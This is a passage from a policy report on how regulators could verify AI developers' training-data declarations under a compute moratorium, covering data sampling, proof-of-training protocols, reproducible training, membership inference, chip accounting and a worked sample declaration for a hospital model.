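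If the sample contains no hazardous documents, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20,000 documents in the whole collection are hazardous. A collection of a billion documents could still contain almost 50,000 hazardous ones.

The reviewer can reduce the work by searching where hazards are likely. Suppose a keyword list selects a tenth of the documents, and that tenth contains 90% of the hazardous ones. Hazardous documents are then nine times as common in that tenth as in the whole collection, and a sample of about 6,700 documents from it is enough. But this sample doesn't cover the other nine tenths, so the list should differ from the one the developer used for filtering.

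Checking the domain mix takes far less reading. If code makes up 7% of the data, a random sample of 10,000 documents will usually estimate that share to within half a percentage point. The reviewer has to draw documents in proportion to the tokens they contribute to the run, including repeats, because a sample from the data pool would measure the wrong mix.

A reviewer can also test the filter by running it on labelled documents the developer has never seen. This gives an independent catch rate and false-alarm rate, provided the test documents resemble the real data.

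Sampling shows what is in the files. It does not show that the developer trained the model on them.

### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to connect a set of files to a finished model. It relies on hashes, short codes computed from a file that change completely if anyone alters a single character. The protocol works roughly as follows:

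1. The developer computes a hash of every item of training data. A public formula turns the hashes, together with a number the developer picks, into a seed that determines the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data.
2. The developer trains the model in that order and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. The verifier receives the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints, and confirms that the starting parameters and the order follow from the seed.
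4. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of having just learned from the data listed before it.
5. The verifier re-runs some segments of the training, from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the resulting parameters with the developer's.

The seed makes it very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that would produce the same model, since changing one document would reshuffle all the others. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public data trust, had pointed out that a developer could train on private data first and on the declared data later. The seed also addresses this problem, because a model that starts from certified random parameters has had no earlier training. But if the developer starts from an existing model, the proof covers only the training done after that point, and the existing model would need its own proof.

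The fourth step uses a side effect of training. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. For each document, the verifier calculates

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the document

and checks that it peaks at the right checkpoint. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and in Pythia models with up to 1 billion. It was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

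The new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute when applied to 1% of the data. For a run at MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, that is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, slightly above the treaty's monitoring threshold. Re-running segments takes additional compute, in proportion to how many the verifier chooses.

The memorisation test worked well against developers who claimed to have used more data than they had. In the GPT-2 experiments, it could distinguish honestly declared segments from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. It could not detect undeclared data, because the verifier has no copy of that data to test. Re-running the affected segment detected it, both when the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind and when they added 5% computer code.

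The verifier still has to pick the right segments. Choi and colleagues describe their methods as heuristics without a mathematical guarantee, and do not expect them to detect small additions, such as a few copyrighted works or a handful of documents planted to change the model's behaviour. This is a serious limit for hazardous content, where a few hundred papers may matter.

The protocol also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer has to commit to the data before training, and the model's attempts do not exist until training begins. A developer could commit to the tasks, the graders and the code, which would confirm those parts of a declaration but leave the attempts unchecked.

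### Re-running training exactly

When Choi and colleagues re-run a segment of training, they have to accept small differences in the result. Computers round numbers at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips add in different orders. A verifier therefore needs a tolerance, and a deviation small enough to fall within it can go undetected.

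The company Gensyn removed this source of error by forcing every operation into a fixed order. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting model, which has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can re-run any of its 80,957 training steps on ordinary hardware, including a different make of chip, and should get exactly the same parameters. Any undeclared document in a step would change the result.

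The declared mix for OPEN-1B is 66.7% web pages, 13.3% educational web pages, 12% code, and 8% science and mathematics. A public seed determines the order of the documents, so an auditor can confirm that the model received them in these shares.

Exact reproducibility made training cost about five times as much as with standard software. The run took about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP by the compute formula, which is below MIRI's monitoring threshold, so nobody has yet shown that the method works at the size of a run that would need an exemption. One machine cannot repeat the whole run in a reasonable time, so Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to check different steps.

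The sampling formula also applies when auditors check only some training steps. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) calculates that checking 10 random steps of a 200-step fine-tuning run has a 5% chance of including a false step if there is only one, and a 41% chance of including at least one if there are 10. The company doing the training has to seal its records before it learns which steps the auditor will check. Sealing prevents later edits, but the records could already be false, so the auditor still has to repeat the computation.

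Xia and colleagues also tested an audit that more often checks steps with unusual changes in the loss or the parameters. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of false learning rate. When the trainer had skipped updates, the records looked normal and the audit took 38% longer than with purely random checks. The researchers set the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor would not know. The method also does not detect harmful data that the developer declared, since the computation would be correct.

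In theory, a developer could use cryptography to prove that it trained on certain data without revealing the data. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say this takes too much computation to be practical for a full training run of a modern language model. Their less demanding method certifies the final checkpoint instead, using test text that an auditor picks after the developer has committed to the parameters. This can support a claim about the model's behavior, but not about its training data.

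### What a tokenizer reveals

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, exists before pre-training begins, so a reviewer could examine it before deciding on an exemption. Most developers build one by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. The order of the merges therefore shows which pairs were common in that sample.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use that record to work out the mix. Suppose the sample contained only English and code. In every 1,000 pairs, "t" followed by "h" occurs 30 times in English and 5 times in code, while a semicolon followed by a new line occurs 20 times in code and never in English. If the tokenizer merged "th" first and *a* is the share of English, then

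30*a* + 5(1 − *a*) ≥ 20(1 − *a*), so *a* ≥ 1/3.

Each of the thousands of later merges adds more conditions like this one, and together they allow only a narrow range of mixes. In tests on tokenizers with known mixes, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for five languages and a little over 1 point for five sources, such as books, web pages and code, which share more vocabulary.

The method suggests that GPT-3.5's tokenizer was trained on a sample that was 63% code, and GPT-4o's on one that was 39% non-English text. But a tokenizer's sample can differ from the model's training data. For Meta's first Llama model, Hayase and colleagues inferred that the tokenizer's sample was 23% books, whereas Meta reported 4.5% for the model's training data. Developers also reuse tokenizers, as Meta did when it extended GPT-3.5's for Llama 3. A mismatch with the declared languages or code share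 therefore justifies little more than a question to the developer.

### Estimating the mix from a finished model

A model's output also reflects its training data. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mix of that data by prompting a model with neutral text, sorting the output into categories with a classifier, and correcting for the classifier's known mistakes. The paper scores the estimate by its overlap with the true mix, so an overlap of 94% means that the estimate puts 6% of the mix in the wrong categories.

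| Categories | Models tested | Overlap with the true mix |
|---|---|---|
| 6 broad sources | 4 | 79–95% |
| 17 narrower sources | 3 | 62–66% |
| 87 programming languages | 1 | 30% |

This method could expose a developer that declared 10% code and used 40%, but it couldn't confirm a declared 3% share of biology papers, because its error is larger than 3%. The reviewer also has to supply the list of categories, so the results leave out any source that isn't on the list.

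Other methods use the model's parameters instead of its output. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mix of data used to fine-tune a model by comparing its parameters with those of the base model, which could help check declarations about post-training data. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) predicts the pre-training mix from the parameters alone, but only for toy models with at most 150,000 parameters.

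### Testing for a particular text

Membership inference means testing whether a model was trained on a given text. Most tests check whether the model predicts the text unusually well. Researchers usually report a test's accuracy as an AUC, the probability that the test gives a higher score to a text from the training set than to one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

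Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined how good such tests can be in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to 1 billion parameters, on known subsets of web text. Even with these models, the test's AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. Of the 1,000 texts that the test flagged most strongly for one model, 287 were not in the training set.

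Those figures come from a pool in which half the texts were in the training set. If a reviewer tested a pool in which only 1% were, about 2.4% of the positive results at the same threshold would be correct. A positive result on a single virology paper would therefore be very weak evidence that the developer had used it.

The tests are also unreliable on larger models. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) applied 18 tests to models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the best test had an average AUC of 0.68. When they replaced the training texts with ones that differed from the comparison texts in date, quality or wording, the scores changed unpredictably, in one case by 0.42. A reviewer would therefore need comparison texts that closely resemble the suspected ones and that the developer certainly did not use. Such texts are hard to find without access to the training data.

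Collections of mathematics problems were the exception. For GSM8K, the school mathematics set discussed earlier, one simple test reached an AUC of 0.99 on the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Membership tests may therefore help a reviewer discover that a developer trained on a benchmark's questions. The tests also work better when a model has trained on the same data repeatedly. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass over the data to 0.80 after ten.

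It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a match. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training set may overlap heavily with a text in it, and that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original. Paraphrases of hazardous knowledge matter as much as the original text.

### Which fields a reviewer can check

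| Declared field | Best available check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and language shares | Random sample of the training files, then re-running segments | Little, if the verifier sees the files and the order |
| Tokens and number of passes | Training code and committed data order | Text generated during reinforcement learning |
| Filtering | Reviewer's own test documents, plus sampling | Rare hazards, and hazards the reviewer does not recognise |
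| Synthetic data | Generation records, with a sample of the outputs reproduced | The true source, if the records are false or missing |
| Reinforcement learning | Inspection of tasks, graders and code | Whether the recorded attempts are the ones the model learned from |
| Benchmark questions in the data | Search of the files, supported by membership tests | Paraphrased questions |
| No other data used | Re-running segments and accounting for the chips | Small additions, and training elsewhere |

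The strongest checks all require access to the data and the training process, which MIRI's draft treaty would give inspectors. A reviewer with only the finished model could catch a gross misstatement of the data mix, but not much else.

### Undeclared data and the state of hardware

To rule out undeclared data, a verifier has to show that the declared run produced the model and that no other training took place. The verifier can check part of the first claim by comparing hashes. If the released model has the same hash as the last checkpoint of the verified run, nobody has trained that copy further, but the developer could still have trained another copy in secret.

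Finding secret training requires accounting for the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into checking that all the work of known data centres is declared and checking that no hidden data centres exist. It describes six approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use attached devices that record network traffic or measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

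In 2025, much of the hardware did not exist or had not been seriously tested. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the chip-based and device-based approaches until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a processor that would sit alongside an AI chip and confirm what the chip had computed. They warn that manufacturers designed current commercial versions for lower stakes than a dispute between states, so adapting those may not be enough. Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the new processors. Examining one device in every 1,000 would give them a 63% chance of catching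 a batch of 1,000 compromised ones.

Re-running training requires no new kind of chip, but it does require a suitable place to run it. Scher and Thiergart note that rival states would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the data or the model, which they call "a tall order". Choi and colleagues also suggest using an isolated cluster of this kind, so that only hashes would have to leave the developer's control beforehand.

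Even good chip accounting would miss small training runs. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 worked solutions in about seven chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, so if inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the remaining 72,000 would be enough to repeat that fine-tuning about 10,000 times. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. To detect a secret dataset of a thousand examples, a regulator would have to rely mainly on information from the developer's staff and on testing the model for abilities that the declared data does not explain.

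## The cases compared, with a sample declaration

MIRI's draft treaty, the EU's two documents and California's AB 2013 ask a developer for quite different things:

| | MIRI's draft treaty | EU public summary | EU confidential documentation | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source categories | No description, but inspectors can see all the data | Categories, large public datasets and most-used websites | Tick-boxes, plus a description of how the developer obtained and chose the data | Sources or owners of the datasets |
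| Domain mix | Inspectors could calculate it | Types of content, without shares | General description, without shares | General characteristics, without shares |
| Synthetic share | No figure | Yes or no | No figure | Yes or no |
| Generating models | Only if the agency asks | Names of models on the market, and information about others | Models and methods | None |
| Hazardous-content filtering | Only if the agency asks | Illegal content only | Methods of detecting sources unsuitable for the intended uses | Whether and why the developer cleaned the data |
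| Timing | Before training | By release in the EU | By release in the EU | Before public release |
| Who may read it | The agency's staff, and American and Chinese inspectors | Anyone | Regulators on request; companies building on the model see part of it | Anyone |

None of the four requires the percentage of data from each domain, the percentage that is synthetic, or the error rates of filters. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could work out the domain mix from the files and the training code, but they would be doing work that the developer should do.

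Unlike the others, AB 2013, now section 3111 of the California Civil Code, requires the dates when the developer first used the datasets. These could give a reviewer a rough idea of which data was added late. The EU requires an update when there is new training data. California requires one after a substantial modification of the system, which includes fine-tuning that materially changes its functionality or performance, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). California's rule is therefore more likely to cover a small dataset with a large effect.

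AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, as well as national defence systems that only a federal agency can use. Leaving military systems out of a public document is understandable, but a moratorium would need a confidential declaration for a military model at least as much as for a medical one.

Transparency Coalition's *How to Format an AI Training Data Declaration* provides a ready-made form with 16 fields for each dataset, half of them about personal information, copyright or licences. The form includes each dataset's size, so a reader could calculate its share of the total, but it has no field for how often the developer trained on the dataset. Developers report synthetic data with a yes or no.

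### A sample declaration

Suppose a company wants to train a model that summarises hospital records, with 100 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens. The compute formula gives

6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is nearly twice the draft treaty's limit, so the company needs an exemption. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the run would occupy 480 H100 chips for six weeks.

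The declaration has three parts. Anyone can read the public part, and the regulator receives and keeps the confidential part. The inspection-only part stays at the company's facility, where the reviewer can examine it under supervision but cannot copy it.

The entries below are invented. The third column shows which of the reviewer's three questions each field helps to answer, where "hazard" means dangerous knowledge.

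| Field | Invented entry | Question | Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and release | Summaries of hospital records for doctors; the model stays on the company's servers | Purpose | Public |
| Size of the run | 100 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens, 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Capability | Public |
| Starting model | None; random starting parameters | Capability | Public |
| Sources | Records from 60 hospitals, two licensed journal archives, one dated web archive, public code and mathematics collections | Purpose | Categories public, suppliers' names confidential |
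| Domain mix | 50% medical, 47% general and scientific, 3% code and mathematics | Purpose, capability | Shares to the nearest 5 points public, full breakdown confidential |
| Reason for non-medical data | A small test model made 40% more errors without general text, and 4% more without code and mathematics | Purpose | Reason public, results confidential |
| Synthetic data | 300 billion training tokens (10%) of rewritten medical text, plus 400,000 example summaries | Capability | Public |
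| Generating models | An open 8-billion-parameter model rewrote the text, and an open 70-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries | Hazard, capability | Public, with names |
| Hazard categories | Excludes methods of making pathogens deadlier or more transmissible; keeps diagnosis, treatment and vaccine trials | Hazard | Public |
| Filter performance | Catches 94% of hazardous documents and wrongly removes 0.5% of the rest; leaves about 1,200 hazardous documents among 2 billion | Hazard | Overall rates public, rates by topic and remaining hazards confidential |
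| Fine-tuning | The 400,000 summaries (1 billion tokens, used twice) and 50,000 preference pairs | Purpose, capability | Confidential |
| Reinforcement learning | None | Purpose, capability | Yes or no public; tasks, graders and amount confidential |
| Test runs | Ten models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 30 billion tokens; predicted score for the full model on short programming tasks: 15–30% | Capability | Prediction confidential, full results inspection-only |
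| Files | Training data, code, keyword list and record of removed documents | All three | Inspection-only |
| Proof of data | One hash covering the data and its order, and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps | Supports the other fields | Hash public, checkpoints inspection-only |
| Changes | New approval for any new source or training stage, or if more than 1% of tokens change category | All three | Public |

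The full domain mix, in billions of tokens and also invented, would look like this:

| Content | Unique tokens | Passes | Pre-training | Mid-training | Share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 120 | 4 | 360 | 120 | 16% |
| Medical journals and textbooks | 105 | 4 | 360 | 60 | 14% |
| Medical web pages | 150 | 2 | 300 | 0 | 10% |
| Rewritten medical text | 150 | 2 | 210 | 90 | 10% |
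| General web pages and books | 1,290 | 1 | 1,266 | 24 | 43% |
| Other science | 120 | 1 | 120 | 0 | 4% |
| Code | 60 | 1 | 57 | 3 | 2% |
| Mathematics | 30 | 1 | 27 | 3 | 1% |
| Total | 2,025 | | 2,700 | 300 | 100% |

Whether an entry should be confidential or inspection-only depends on who would receive it if it were confidential. Under the draft treaty, "confidential" entries would go to at least the American and Chinese governments. Patient records and the filter's keyword list should not be shared that widely, nor should the full results of the test runs, which a rival could use to design its own data mix.

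A reviewer who can't keep a copy of material held at the facility will struggle to compare it with the company's next application. The breakdown by stage is therefore in the confidential part, even though it is commercially sensitive. Without it, the reviewer could not tell what had changed between two runs.

### Testing the form with two changes

Suppose that, after filing, the company replaces 150 billion tokens of medical text (5% of the total) with 100 billion tokens of code and 50 billion of mathematics. It trains on its medical web pages once instead of twice, and takes the added code and mathematics from collections it has already listed.

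In a separate scenario, the company keeps its original mix but adds a short stage of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The stage has 500 steps of 512 attempts, and the attempts average 8,000 tokens. This table compares the fields in a truthful, updated declaration with the original entries:

| Field | 5% moved to code and mathematics | Reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, tokens and compute | Unchanged | Unchanged after rounding |
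| Sources | Unchanged | Changed only if the company lists the tasks as a source |
| Domain mix for the whole run | Code and mathematics rise from 3% to 8% | Unchanged |
| Domain mix by stage | Shows when the model sees the extra code and mathematics | Unchanged |
| Passes | Medical web pages fall from 2 to 1 | Unchanged |
| Synthetic data and generating models | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless the form counts the model's own attempts |
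| Hazard categories and filter | Little or no change | Unchanged |
| Reinforcement learning | Unchanged | Shows the tasks, graders and amount of practice |
| Test runs | Changed if the company repeats them with the new mix | Changed if the company tests the new stage |
| Hash of the data | Changed, without showing how | Changed only if it also covers the tasks |

The domain mix shows the move to code and mathematics most clearly. Even in the rounded public figures, medical text would fall from 50% to 45%, and code and mathematics would rise from 5% to 10%. Training a model of this size on 150 billion tokens takes 9 × 10²² FLOP, nine times the draft treaty's monitoring threshold.

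The table by stage matters if the company makes the whole switch in mid-training. Code and mathematics would then rise from 2% to 52% of that stage, while medical text would fall from 90% to 40%. The shares for the whole run would be the same as if the company had spread the change across pre-training.

An EU public summary could be identical before and after the move, since the company would tick the same boxes and the same size band. A California filing could also stay the same. On the EU's confidential form, the company would still report 3.0 × 10¹² tokens, and a general description mentioning medicine, science and code would still be true.

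A weakness of the domain mix is that it depends on how the company labels its data. The company could label the source code of hospital software as medical text and report a smaller change. The form should therefore classify code as code whatever its subject, and the reviewer should check a sample of the files.

The reviewer also can't tell from the change how much better the model will be at programming, because experiments show that this depends on which data is used as well as its share. The company would need to repeat its test runs. It would also need a new justification, since a benefit from the original 90 billion tokens of code and mathematics is no evidence that doctors need 240 billion.

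Reinforcement learning is much harder to see in the form. The model writes about 2 billion tokens during the stage. At 2 operations per parameter to generate each token and 6 to train on it, the total is

8 × 10¹¹ × (2.05 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP,

or less than 0.1% of the original run. Only the reinforcement learning field directly describes the new stage. If the company falsely left "None" there, no other figure in the declaration would contradict it. The reviewer would have to notice that the released model differed from the last checkpoint of the declared training, or that it scored far above the predicted 15–30% on programming tasks.

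The draft treaty might not require the company to report this stage. Article II defines post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training", which suggests the stage would count as a separate run. At 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, that run would be too small to need a report or approval. Inspectors could approve a hospital model, and the company could then train it to write software without telling them. To prevent this, the agency could make an exemption conditional on approval of all later training of the model, however small.

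The EU's confidential documentation covers reinforcement learning better than its public summary. The *Model Documentation Form* includes a 400-word description of the main training stages and what the developer designed the model to optimise for, so a developer answering honestly would probably mention the programming tasks. The public template's synthetic data section appears to leave out this kind of practice.

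### Costs to developers

The law firm Goodwin (2025) considers assembling comprehensive documentation of training datasets one of the main difficulties of complying with AB 2013. Reconstructing the history of an old dataset can be slow or impossible. For models released before August 2025, the European Commission says developers may leave gaps in the public summary if finding the information would be a disproportionate burden, but they must identify and justify each gap.

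An exempted run is a new project, so the company can record most of the answers as it prepares the data. It already needs the token counts and the number of passes for the training itself. The hospital model's ten test runs would take 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, 0.1% of the main run's compute. Labelling documents to measure the filter's error rates may cost more, because it requires people who can recognise hazardous biology.

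Some developers would still find the full form too much. Standards bodies face the same problem. NIST, the US standards agency, published its *Extended Outline* (2025) as an early step towards a standard for documenting datasets and models. NIST asks reviewers whether the templates balance detail and flexibility, and which parts should be required, recommended or suggested.

A moratorium could vary the requirements with the size of the run. A university just above the monitoring threshold might file only the purpose, the starting model, the domain shares, the generating models and any reinforcement learning tasks. A run of any size whose data includes pathogen sequences would also need to complete the hazard fields. For an exempted run, most fields should be compulsory, because the company is asking for permission to exceed a limit that applies to everyone else.

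Precise fields can also help developers. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law does not define "high-level" and has no provisions to protect trade secrets. A company therefore has to guess how much to disclose, and everything it discloses is public. With the sample form, it would know which figures to give and who could read them.

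### The risk of helping rivals

xAI's lawsuit against California is the main test so far of whether a training data summary gives away trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argued that its datasets and how it uses them are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In a later filing, it argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, as Popular AI reported.

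In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. The company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. xAI appealed, and the appeal court heard arguments on 18 November but had published no decision by 28 November.

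The ruling offers little guidance on a form as detailed as the sample. xAI could not identify a specific secret that a high-level summary would expose, but the hospital company could point to several in its declaration, such as the number of passes and the mid-training mix. Those entries are also among the most useful for predicting capability, so removing everything valuable to a rival would leave the reviewer with little more than the EU's public summary.

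The judge also distinguished between making a company speak directly to the public and making it report to the government. Under a 2025 appeals court precedent, requirements to inform the public generally face the strictest constitutional test unless they concern commercial speech. The judge thought AB 2013 probably concerned commercial speech and applied a less demanding test, but still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech claim. In the United States, the public part of a declaration may therefore be more open to legal challenge than the confidential part, although it contains far less information.

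That is not a good reason to drop the public part. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that technology companies control what the public can learn about AI systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. Under a moratorium, people would also have an interest in knowing why one company may train a model that others may not. The purpose, the size of the run and the rounded domain shares would partly explain this. A competitor would learn little from them, since the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 have published much more detailed recipes.

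A leak of the confidential part would do more harm. Besides the commercial damage, a leaked recipe could help someone train a stronger model without exceeding the moratorium's FLOP limit. A regulator should therefore collect only entries that could change its decision. The hospital model's breakdown by stage meets that standard, because moving 150 billion tokens between stages could turn an acceptable application into one that needs a new justification. The exact settings of the company's quality filters probably don't meet it, and inspectors who need them can read them in the code at the facility.
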